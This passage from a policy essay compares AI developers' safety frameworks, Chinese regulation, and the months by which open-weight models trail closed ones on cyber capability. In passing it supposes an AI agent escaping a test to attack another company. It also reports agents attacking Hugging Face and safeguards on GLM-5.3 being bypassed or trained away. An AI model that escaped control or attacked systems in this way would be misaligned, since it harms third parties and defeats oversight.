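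More companies may also come to need a framework. Pistillo noted that DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at only about $5.6 million, and that falling costs would let more companies build frontier models. An agreement among five or six leading developers would then cover a smaller share of potentially dangerous models.

A developer can have a framework without being careful. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI, which has a framework, an overall score of 0.65, lower than Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. The institute thought the two Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

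### What Chinese developers have instead

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to register many public AI services with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard issued in April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to check for. California's law requires developers to publish a framework but not to get this kind of approval before release, so Chinese developers face stricter rules in this respect.

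However, the Chinese assessments mostly cover content, discrimination, fair dealing and individual rights. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the rules aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, with little on preventing catastrophes. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon could still pass the assessments.

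In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the risks they found. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

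AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* argues that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. Both include a promise to test models and manage the risks. But the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote include no deadline for publishing a framework and no level of danger at which a company would stop. The closest thing to a threshold is the promise to define risk baselines, which a company can do without disclosing them.

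Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. DeepSeek may therefore have internal rules about dangerous capabilities, but if so, outsiders can't check whether it follows them, and rivals can't copy them.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework much more like the Western ones. They issued a second version a year later. The framework sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger precautions, and "red lines", which can lead a developer to restrict a model's release or further development. It has the same if-then structure that METR proposed in 2023, but it was meant as an example for developers to adopt, and it binds no company.

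Z.ai has since come closer. In November 2026, its staff and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The document starts from the fact that a developer loses most of its control over a model once it publishes the weights. The developer can no longer see who uses the model, block an account or withdraw the model, and others can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

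The document therefore recommends that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after further training, instead of by how it behaves on release. It also recommends lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A model in its green zone can go straight to full release, one in the yellow zone needs a restricted or gradual release, and one in the red zone has to wait. Z.ai doesn't promise in the document to follow these recommendations, so it remains a non-adopter, but outsiders can now judge its releases against a standard it helped to write.

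Staff from other Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax) contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which similarly recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and setting thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It carries a disclaimer that the contributors' employers don't necessarily agree. Their involvement is evidence that Chinese developers know the idea of a safety framework well, but much weaker evidence that they intend to adopt one.

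### When one careless developer is enough

Some risks fall each time another developer becomes careful. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of a serious accident, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking another company, and that adopting a framework cuts that to 0.5%. If the accidents are independent, the annual chance of at least one is about 18% when nobody has a framework, 8% when eight developers have one, and 5% when all ten do. The eight adopters therefore remove most of the avoidable risk even if the other two never adopt a framework.

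An attacker can choose which model to misuse. If ten models are equally good at helping to make a weapon and nine have effective classifiers, the attacker can use the tenth. The least careful developer with a capable enough model therefore largely determines how safe everyone is from misuse.

Misuse doesn't depend entirely on the least careful developer, because some would-be attackers will try one popular model and give up. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so mainly well-resourced groups can do it. But one skilled team could remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy, which ordinary users could then run without repeating that work. Nine careful developers will probably stop the less determined attackers, but most of the determined ones could still use another developer's model.

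Some developers that release open models have also published frameworks, including Meta and NVIDIA. But a developer can't rely on classifiers running on its own servers to safeguard an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues think one of the most durable options is to remove hazardous material from the training data, since a user can't reactivate knowledge that a model never had. However, a user can still give the model the missing information and ask it to help.

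Non-adopters can also make the adopters less careful. In the earlier payoff example, a third developer that always raced lowered the payoff from caution for Northgate and Calder. The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern in leading developers' statements about pausing. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all said they could support a pause in frontier development, but only if other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Under that condition, the others would keep going if even one capable developer refused to stop.

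### A lead of four to seven months

How much a non-adopter adds to the risk of misuse depends on how far its models are behind the best ones. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

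The American government's testing centre, CAISI, got a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On cybersecurity, the model was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Both institutes measured a few models on particular tests, and the gap may differ for biology. Still, two governments working separately found that a company without a framework was about half a year or less behind companies that have one.

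Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may have narrowed the gap further. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these figures at the time.

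Anthropic later ran its own tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic also found that it could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards fairly easily. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open ones, but it was also conceding that a cheaper competitor nearly matched its own model on this benchmark.

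A lead of a few months is useful if defenders can act within it. Anthropic has let only vetted organisations use Mythos, so they can look for flaws in their own software before most attackers have anything comparable. If an equivalent open model arrives five months later, a company that can repair its software in two months will be ready, but a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old equipment will not.

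The lead helps less against dangers that take years to prepare for. Tse and colleagues list mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders as one way a society can make itself harder to harm. A country without such screening would probably need more than seven months to pass a law and get every supplier to comply. Nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a closed developer can strengthen its safeguards after discovering a problem.

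The size of the lead also limits how long leading developers can delay a model for safety before followers catch up. If open models are four to seven months behind, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 uses up between a fifth and a third of the lead, unless the followers slow down too. Meta took 17 months to publish a framework, at least twice as long as followers would need to match a given frontier model at today's gap.

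### Which pressures reach a non-adopter?

Customers may discourage a developer from adopting a framework. Many choose open models because they can inspect and alter them or run them on their own computers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face said it had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Z.ai argues that small security teams and free-software developers should have powerful tools too, not only the organisations that a few closed developers select. This argument is reasonable, so a safeguard that restricts access could reduce the goodwill that attracts people to Z.ai's models.

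Competition for staff also puts little pressure on developers to adopt a framework where no local employer has one. An engineer choosing between DeepSeek and Z.ai can't reward either company for publishing a framework. Some non-adopters engage with public comparisons more than others. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral didn't.

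Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that a leader's example can influence a non-adopter. On 14 August, Z.ai announced the model but held back the weights, citing the risk that people could use it for attacks as well as defence. Selected security partners got access first. A researcher at Concordia AI told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai's announcement also echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving vetted organisations access to Mythos.

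The order of events and the similar wording suggest that Z.ai was borrowing from Anthropic. However, both companies had built models that were unusually good at finding flaws, which was reason enough for each to be cautious, and Z.ai presented its launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Axios saw a wider pattern of Chinese developers pressing ahead on cybersecurity while some American ones slowed down.

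The precaution was also brief. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. That was ten business days after the announcement, and several evaluation organisations consider twice as long necessary for testing, although Z.ai may have started earlier. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos have no fixed end. Z.ai seems to have copied the first stage of Anthropic's practice but left out the part that would have conflicted with its own business.

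Companies that host open models could apply more pressure. Hugging Face and China's ModelScope could refuse a model that came without test results, or ask users to identify themselves before downloading it. But Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy, so these measures would work better for getting information from developers than for keeping a dangerous model from attackers.

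Governments are the most promising source of pressure. Mistral already has duties under European law. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain frameworks, and they argue that this would fit into the country's existing emergency preparedness system. China already requires companies to get approval before release, so it could add such a requirement to a familiar process. A voluntary promise to foreign governments has been much less effective with Z.ai, which missed the Seoul deadline without any obvious penalty.

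### Why the leaders' norms still matter

Supporters of a race to the top have a good reply to Adler's objection. UK AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, and the most capable have consistently been closed. Most companies that make the leading closed models have frameworks. A new danger is therefore likely to appear first at a developer that has promised to look for it and can warn others while still controlling access to the model.

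If some developers never adopt a framework, safeguards on the leading models mainly delay misuse. Many attackers who could otherwise use a new ability immediately have to wait until a less careful developer catches up. That delay is worth a lot if people use it to repair software or write regulations, but very little otherwise. The benefit of preventing accidents inside the leading companies doesn't depend on whether other developers adopt a framework.

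The leaders can also work out sensible precautions before the followers need them. Z.ai didn't have to invent the idea of giving defenders early access, and it could choose a longer first stage for its next model.

This reply depends on the adopters staying ahead. If DeepSeek or Z.ai built the first model with some dangerous new ability, the public would have no published threshold to hold the company to, and might learn of the danger only after the weights were available. Z.ai already reports that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, though not at exploiting them. Even if the adopters stay ahead, their caution does less good as their lead shrinks. A developer with a two-month lead that spent one month testing a model would have only one month left to warn software companies before anyone could download a similar model.
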